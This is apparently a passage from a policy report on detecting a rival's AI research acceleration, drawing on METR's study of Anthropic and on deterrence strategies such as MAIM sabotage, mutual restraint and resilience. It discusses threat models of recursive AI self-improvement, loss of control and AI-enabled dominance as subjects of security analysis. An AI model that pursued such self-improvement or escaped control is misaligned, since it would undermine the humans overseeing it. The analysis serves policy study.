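The 20 months come from Huawei's Horinger campus, and the three months for a measure to take effect come from the grace period in the American cloud rule of November 2026. For the research case, CAISI published its test of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. The 2.5 months for assessment is roughly how long METR spent examining Anthropic. The three months before release is also based on Anthropic. It finished training one model in July, and the model was still unreleased when METR reported on November 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

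In the research case, the response would come six weeks too late even if officials decided on it immediately. It might also achieve little, since a ban on new chips does not affect those the rival already owns. In the data centre case, there seems to be ample time, but only if officials decide within about 15 months. The United States took longer than that to blacklist Megaspeed after opening an inquiry into it.

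### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A developer could realistically double the pace at which it improves its models, because Anthropic appears to have done so. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR studied the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The estimated doubling is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks.

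The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

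METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

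The doubling may be an overestimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But future progress could be faster than estimated if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion.

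Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not have settled the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in August. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July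 models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company with all its own data cannot tell whether it has crossed its threshold, a foreign government has little hope of working out exactly when it did.

### What outsiders could see

Outsiders who relied on public benchmarks had less reason to suspect a doubling. In August 2026, ten months after Anthropic's trend changed, Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to IFP. By then, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend.

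One likely reason for the difference is that a chart of the best models from all developers can hide an acceleration at one of them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the overall frontier sped up about twofold in 2024 mainly because OpenAI did. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary public index when they are plotted separately. By then, the overall trend already included OpenAI's earlier acceleration.

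If a Chinese developer doubled its pace of progress while still behind, a chart of the frontier would likewise not show the speedup until that developer overtook the leading American ones. Observers therefore need a separate trend line for each developer.

Even with separate lines, it takes time to distinguish a real change from noise. Leading models gain about two points a month on Epoch AI's index, so an eight-month lag is about 16 points. Individual scores are uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If a rival that had been keeping pace with the leader doubled its speed, it would gain an extra two points a month, and would exceed that margin of error in just under two months. If it sped up by only 30 percent, that would take about six months, but it would then need 27 months to catch up. The fraction of the available time that passes before the change stands out is the same in both cases:

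margin of error ÷ size of the gap = 3.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 22 percent.

A slow acceleration is harder to notice but gives observers more time to notice it. Assessing the change, deciding how to respond and acting take about as long either way, so these steps are the bigger problem when a rival speeds up sharply. Observers also have to wait for the rival to release models, and may need two or three releases to distinguish a lasting change from a single good result.

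Company announcements can provide earlier clues. Anthropic disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

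Revenue is another public clue, but it can suggest an acceleration that is not happening. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth was bound to rise as Anthropic's share increased. If two companies start at the same size and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

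### Why the indicators may not settle the question

Better data might still leave experts divided. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The participants had four different pictures of automated AI research:

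- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- In a fizzle, AI takes over the work, but further improvements become so hard to find that capability levels off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the speed of the whole.
- In an expanding pie, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

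These can look alike at first. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 55 percent of a company's research 12 times as fast, the figure Anthropic's staff gave for their own productivity. Research as a whole then goes about twice as fast. If AI never helps with the other 45 percent, the overall speed-up cannot exceed about 2.2 times, however good AI becomes. But if the share rises to 95 percent, research goes almost eight times as fast. An observer who measured a doubling could not tell from that figure alone whether the speed-up was near its limit or would grow much larger.

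Toner and colleagues add that both sides can explain away inconvenient evidence. People who expect rapid progress may treat an AI weakness as a software problem that somebody will soon fix. People who expect slow progress may say that AI has so far automated only the tasks that are easiest to define and check. The workshop therefore concluded that it may be difficult either to detect an explosive acceleration in advance or to rule one out. The participants still wanted much better data, and proposed many indicators, including these:

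| Indicator | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of programming and running experiments | Anyone, after a model's release | Real research is messier |
| Tests of choosing ideas and directing research | Few tests exist | Good scores may appear only shortly before full automation |
| Compute used for experiments designed by AI | The company | It has to decide which experiments count |
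| Lag between internal use and public release | The company | Commercial reasons can change it too |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed training loss | The company | Leaves out gains from reinforcement learning |
| Hiring and layoffs | Partly visible in job advertisements | Changes late if AI takes over quickly |
| New tasks that only people can do | The company's researchers | Hard to count |

Companies hold most of the informative indicators internally. A company that considers them commercially sensitive could show them only to auditors and a few officials. This would help a government monitor its own companies, but the government would still need an agreement or espionage to see a foreign rival's figures.

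METR has begun to test more of the work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that judgement is still a bottleneck. Success on such tasks by later models would be a more worrying sign than another high score in programming.

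### Four problems with watching a rival

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why countries may fail to follow each other's progress. Arnold was criticising a plan to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their projects, but the same problems affect any strategy that depends on observation. Evidence since then supports some of the four reasons more than others.

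The first problem Arnold raises is that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress. A country might think chips stockpiled for a national cloud service were meant for a dangerous project, or it might miss a better algorithm altogether. Anthropic's acceleration strongly supports this, because it did not come from faster growth in training compute, and somebody who only counted the company's chips would probably have missed it. Arnold suggests also tracking algorithms, model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy. Tracking these would have helped detect DeepSeek's progress with R1, but developers can keep most of them secret.

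The second problem is that a breakthrough could be over before a rival understood it. Arnold mentions scenarios in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No measurement so far suggests anything that fast. Even at triple speed, the top of METR's range, a rival would need four months to close an eight-month lag. That is long enough to notice the change but probably too short for a government to make decisions at its usual pace.

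Third, Arnold expects development to spread across many laboratories and sites, which would strain intelligence agencies. Moonshot, for example, has reportedly used chips from at least two cloud companies. But the number of leading developers is still manageable. If each needed as much attention as METR gave Anthropic, 30 people could study a dozen at once. Getting the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily would be harder.

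The fourth problem is that spying can worsen the rivalry, because an agency that learns how fast a rival is advancing may also learn how to advance faster. Anthropic redacted METR's report out of the same concern. Developers could disclose their rate of progress without revealing what drives it, but a government that distrusts its rival would still want to verify that rate, and would need some of the secret material to do so.

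### Gradual or sudden

The case for gradual progress starts with how far AI still is from doing research on its own. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified version of this argument, an improvement worth one point helps AI find further improvements worth r points, which lead to others worth r² points, and so on:

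1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

If the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach r = 1, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the original point eventually grows to only 1.1 to 1.25 points. The gains stop fading only when r reaches 1. A shortage of chips for experiments and diminishing returns both hold r down. Returns diminish because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

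Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded at 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80 percent success rate, they could handle tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Benchmark trends implied about four hours for one of OpenAI's models, or 16 times as long. The two kinds of task differ, so the ratio is only approximate, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. In November, Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

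In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Much of Anthropic's acceleration therefore still depends on how fast people can work.

The case for a sudden gain is that success at long tasks can rise steeply when success at short ones improves a little. If a project consists of ten short tasks and a model succeeds at each 86 percent of the time, it completes the whole project only

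0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22 percent

of the time. At 98 percent per task, it would complete the project 82 percent of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that the model cannot go back and fix them. But it does show how models that constantly need help could become able to work alone after a fairly modest improvement. OpenAI's low figures are therefore reassuring about the present but less so about the next year.

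Some of Anthropic's results also suggest that AI's judgement is improving. IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open research problem in AI safety by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23 percent. But this was a single project with an easily measured goal, and METR's tests of judgement gave much less impressive results.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, extrapolated from Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, Naam notes that in the same data, Anthropic reported no research task that AI had completed entirely by itself, so the projection extends the trend to a level of automation not yet observed. But past forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration,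 and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AI progress has clearly accelerated recently, but for reasons that are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up from reasoning models in 2024 on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 also came from reasoning models, which had given OpenAI the same benefit a year earlier. If so, AI's help with research would explain less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

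In 2027, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level if it gained once from a better training method, but rise again if AI's help with research is compounding. The evidence so far favours changes that take months over ones that take days. But distinguishing the two explanations will probably require several more model releases, and a rival that reached triple speed could close an eight-month lag before then.

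## Responding to a detected gain without starting a conflict

Observers may need several model releases to judge how fast a rival is accelerating, so a government will often have to respond before it knows how large the gain is. This favours responses that the government can start quickly and undo if it has misjudged the gain, but few responses allow both.

| Response | How quickly it acts | Can the government reverse it? |
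|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Days | Yes |
| Publishing the evidence | Days | No, though it can issue a correction |
| Demand for inspection | Weeks if the rival has already agreed to inspections, otherwise perhaps never | Yes, but a refusal leaves both sides more suspicious |
| Tighter controls | Months for rented chips, years for chipmaking tools | Yes, but the rival may have found other suppliers by then |
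| Sanctions | Days or weeks | Legally yes, but domestic politics may make it hard |
| Faster domestic development | Months on existing chips, about two years with new data centres | Hardly, because nobody can unlearn the research |
| Stronger defences | Weeks for software fixes, years for infrastructure | It rarely needs to |

These timings are rough, and they start only once the government has decided. Deciding can take longer than everything else, as it did with Megaspeed.

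A private warning lets the rival explain itself, or stop, without backing down in public. But the rival also learns that it is being watched, so its next gain may be harder to detect. Publishing the evidence can persuade allies and alert suppliers, but it may expose a source, and an error is hard to retract. Kratsios publicly linked Moonshot to banned chips in Thailand, and later accounts disagreed about which chips were used to train K3. A government's demand for inspection is more persuasive if it offers the rival the same access in return.

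Sanctions are harsher than chip controls because they can cut a company off from banks and from customers that have nothing to do with AI. The rival's government can therefore easily treat them as an attack on its whole economy.

Faster development and stronger defences put no direct pressure on the rival. Suppose a rival eight months behind starts advancing at twice the leader's speed. If the leader raises its own pace by half, the rival needs 16 months to catch up instead of eight. An essay by Kreps in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) makes a different case for speed, that it would shorten a dangerous period of ambiguity. But the leader would have less time to make its own systems safe, and the rival would probably speed up too. Stronger defences are useful even if the alarm was false, since a hospital with better computer security is safer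 from any attacker.

### When to act and when to wait

A government that suspects a rival is close to a decisive gain can err by confronting a rival that is not close to one, or by waiting while the rival completes one. Suppose the government puts the loss from a rival's decisive gain at 100 and the loss of trade and goodwill from tighter controls at 5. Suppose also that the controls would have an even chance of preventing the gain.

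| | Rival is near a decisive gain | Rival is not near one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Expected loss of 55 (the cost of 5, plus half of 100) | Loss of 5 |
| Wait | Loss of 100 | No loss |

Acting is better on average if the probability that the rival is near a decisive gain exceeds

cost of acting ÷ (chance that it works × loss from the gain) = 5 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 10 percent.

Other responses have different thresholds. The figures below are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify one response and not another.

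| Response | Cost | Chance that it works | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Tighter controls | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Attack on the rival's project | 40 | 50% | 80% |

In the earlier example of analysts screening 1,000 data centres, a single flag had about an 8 percent chance of being correct, and matching flags from two independent methods had about a 62 percent chance. If every hidden project were decisive, a single flag would justify a private warning but not tighter controls. Two matching flags would justify the controls but still not an attack. If the harm from an attack were greater than 50, because it might start a war, attacking would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain the flag was correct.

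People who disagree about how to respond often disagree about how large the loss would be. Someone who thinks a country could live with second place might put the loss at 50 instead of 100, which would raise the threshold for controls to 20 percent. Stronger defences also raise the threshold, because they reduce what a rival could do with its gain.

A government can also investigate first. Suppose a month's investigation would establish whether the rival is near a decisive gain, but would reduce the chance that controls work from 50 to 40 percent. If p is the probability that the rival is near such a gain, the expected loss is 5 + 50p from acting at once and 65p from investigating and then acting only if necessary. Investigating first is therefore better only if p is below one third.

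### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a much more dangerous way to deter a rival. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance over everyone else. The paper combines MAIM with limits on the spread of dangerous AI and efforts to stay competitive. Unlike the responses above, MAIM relies on a threat that would be an act of conflict if carried out.

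The best case for deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage starts from the claim that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might be able to defeat even a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system.

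MAIM is meant to make this situation more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects alarmed them, begin with mild measures and escalate only if the rival carried on. The threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections, which could eventually supplement spying, but the threat would remain in place to enforce any agreement. Today's largest AI projects are hard to protect, so a government running one would have to take the threat seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through the years before states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify.

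### Would the threat work?

The critics' most basic complaint is that nobody can say when a rival has gone too far. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: the rival must cross it to reach its goal, others can monitor it, and each side can communicate it clearly. The other four are that the deterring state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the harm it threatens outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival responds to incentives.

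Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. A rival could also approach it in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. MAIM is also circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out their threat to attack, but MAIM relies on that threat to obtain the inspections.

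Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work even if the line is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

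METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that acceleration takes months, which leaves some time to react. But even Anthropic was unsure how close it was to its own threshold, and a vague red line works better when the forbidden act is obvious, such as causing a blackout.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a rival. MIRI expects it to cause only delays, since a developer can repair the damage and continue. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the two countries commonly sabotaged each other and kept developing AI, but more slowly. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, added that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop the rival, because it would steer the rival away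 from the riskiest methods and make it spend resources on protection. If the rival then ignored every warning, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions.

The greatest danger is that one act of sabotage leads to another. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They judge that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of retaliation that survive, retaliation that succeeds, and continued state control of the weapons. They also point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance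 to the risk of a nuclear response.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not need all seven, because it works by disrupting a project in advance rather than by retaliating. They attribute most of the escalation risk to the race, since states that cannot see each other's progress will be tempted to strike early under any policy. Their point about the race is fair, but it does not show that an official threat reduces the temptation to strike early. Such a threat could increase the temptation if each side starts preparing to carry it out.

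Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put numbers on the argument, using the United States as the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

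Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, whether threatened or carried out, slows AI development as its advocates predict. The same numbers give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney notes that the last two claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, so neither figure is precise. But they suggest that a policy with a fair chance of working could also have a substantial chance of starting a war.

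MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Other states could then see a violation sooner and have more time to respond peacefully. But everybody would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or get them later.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM, a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. This proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, depends on a different forecast from MAIM's. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Because discoveries will need testing and factories will need building, even a large lead in AI would take years to become a large lead in power. Mazarr sees a more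 likely danger in a growing series of separate disasters, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the electricity supply. Few of these would come from another great power, so attacking China's data centres would do little about them.

The strategy has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States would make the promise part of its official doctrine and be open about its posture. The two countries could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also hold back in using new abilities, so as not to appear bent on subjugating others.
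- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and build systems to detect misuse or loss of control and trace attacks to their source. Mazarr thinks such reporting will come to matter more than reporting on foreign armies.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and adopting AI so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.
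- **Resilience.** The United States would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity. Society more broadly would need much better computer security, trained staff, plans for disaster recovery and practice at working when systems fail.

Resilience is central, and Mazarr and the advocates of MAIM disagree about it most. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so its advocates warn against heavy protection and would treat it as a sign of bad intentions. Mazarr argues that this misreads the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that the other's weapons would survive a first strike, which left neither with a reason to strike first.

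As Mazarr acknowledges, the promise of restraint would not be enough by itself because the two governments trust each other so little. Both countries could also undermine it by continuing to invest to avoid falling behind, since each would see the other as racing.

The main weakness in Mazarr's argument is his forecast that progress will be gradual. He concedes that everything could change if one profound threshold appeared and a country faced strategic defeat. Progress since he wrote has been gradual in the sense that it has taken months, but that might still feel sudden to a leader whose rival was catching up.

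### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further and plan for the possibility that a rival gets ahead in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at most important tasks. They do not try to win the race or slow it down. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever leads, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

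Frelinger and Mueller describe a strategy inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not cripple it, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. An adversary that expected both efforts to succeed would have less reason to attack first or to use a temporary lead to start a war.

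According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review of the paper, the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to produce countermeasures quickly and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military applications. The review reports that Frelinger and Mueller reject a sprint to AGI because it relies on too many assumptions at once: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33 percent.

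The review's main criticism is that it may be impossible to ride out a lead that keeps growing. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, an AI system that does research might improve itself. By the time an agency had countered one weapon, the rival could have built several better ones. The strategy therefore works best if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects. The reviewer also thinks that protection, spare capacity and new agencies would cost more than the paper suggests, and might slow innovation.

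Unless it is purely digital, a new weapon usually has to be built, tested and given to soldiers, which leaves more traces than a better algorithm does. It is therefore less contradictory than the review suggests to doubt that a government can detect AGI while relying on that government to detect dangerous applications.

Resilience could help even a country that is second to develop advanced AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that what matters is how much of AI's benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the leader gains 10 a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to such problems. A rival that starts a year later, with the same gains but losses of only 2, will catch up four years after the leader started and then pull ahead. Jackson is writing about the costs of using AI, so the argument does not cover a leader that uses its advantage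 to attack.

### When limits provoke

The act-or-wait table left out the harm that any response can do by changing the rival's behaviour. A rival under tighter controls may conclude that the leader is close to a breakthrough, start a crash programme and hide it. Suppose a rival is not near a decisive gain, but the controls create a 5 percent chance that it makes one. The expected loss from a false alarm then doubles from 5 to 10, and the probability needed to justify the controls rises from 10 to 18 percent.

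Defensive measures can also provoke a rival. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. A government can reduce this risk by first protecting hospitals, power grids and ordinary software, since those defences are hard to mistake for a threat.

Beliefs about the benefits of being first matter as much as the response measures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which a simulated national security adviser led players through an AI crisis. Players' views on how much the first country would gain shaped which risky responses they considered. An assurance that makes coming second less frightening could therefore make those responses less attractive.

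It is hard to make an assurance believable. The United States could promise not to use superior AI to overthrow the Chinese government, but Delaney doubts that an earlier promise would bind it once it was dominant. It could instead build the promise into its AI systems by training them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of systems without that rule. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need some way to verify that it had done so.

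Smaller assurances are easier to keep. A government that tightens controls can state which behaviour prompted them and what would end them, and can set them to expire unless renewed. It can exempt ordinary commercial uses. It can also accept a similar limit on its own developers, which is more convincing because the government gives something up.

Shared dangers give both sides another reason to accept such terms. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. When the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, the two countries can, under some conditions, cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Governments would do better to negotiate the terms before anyone detects a large gain, because afterwards the side that is behind may see a promise of restraint as an attempt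 to buy time.
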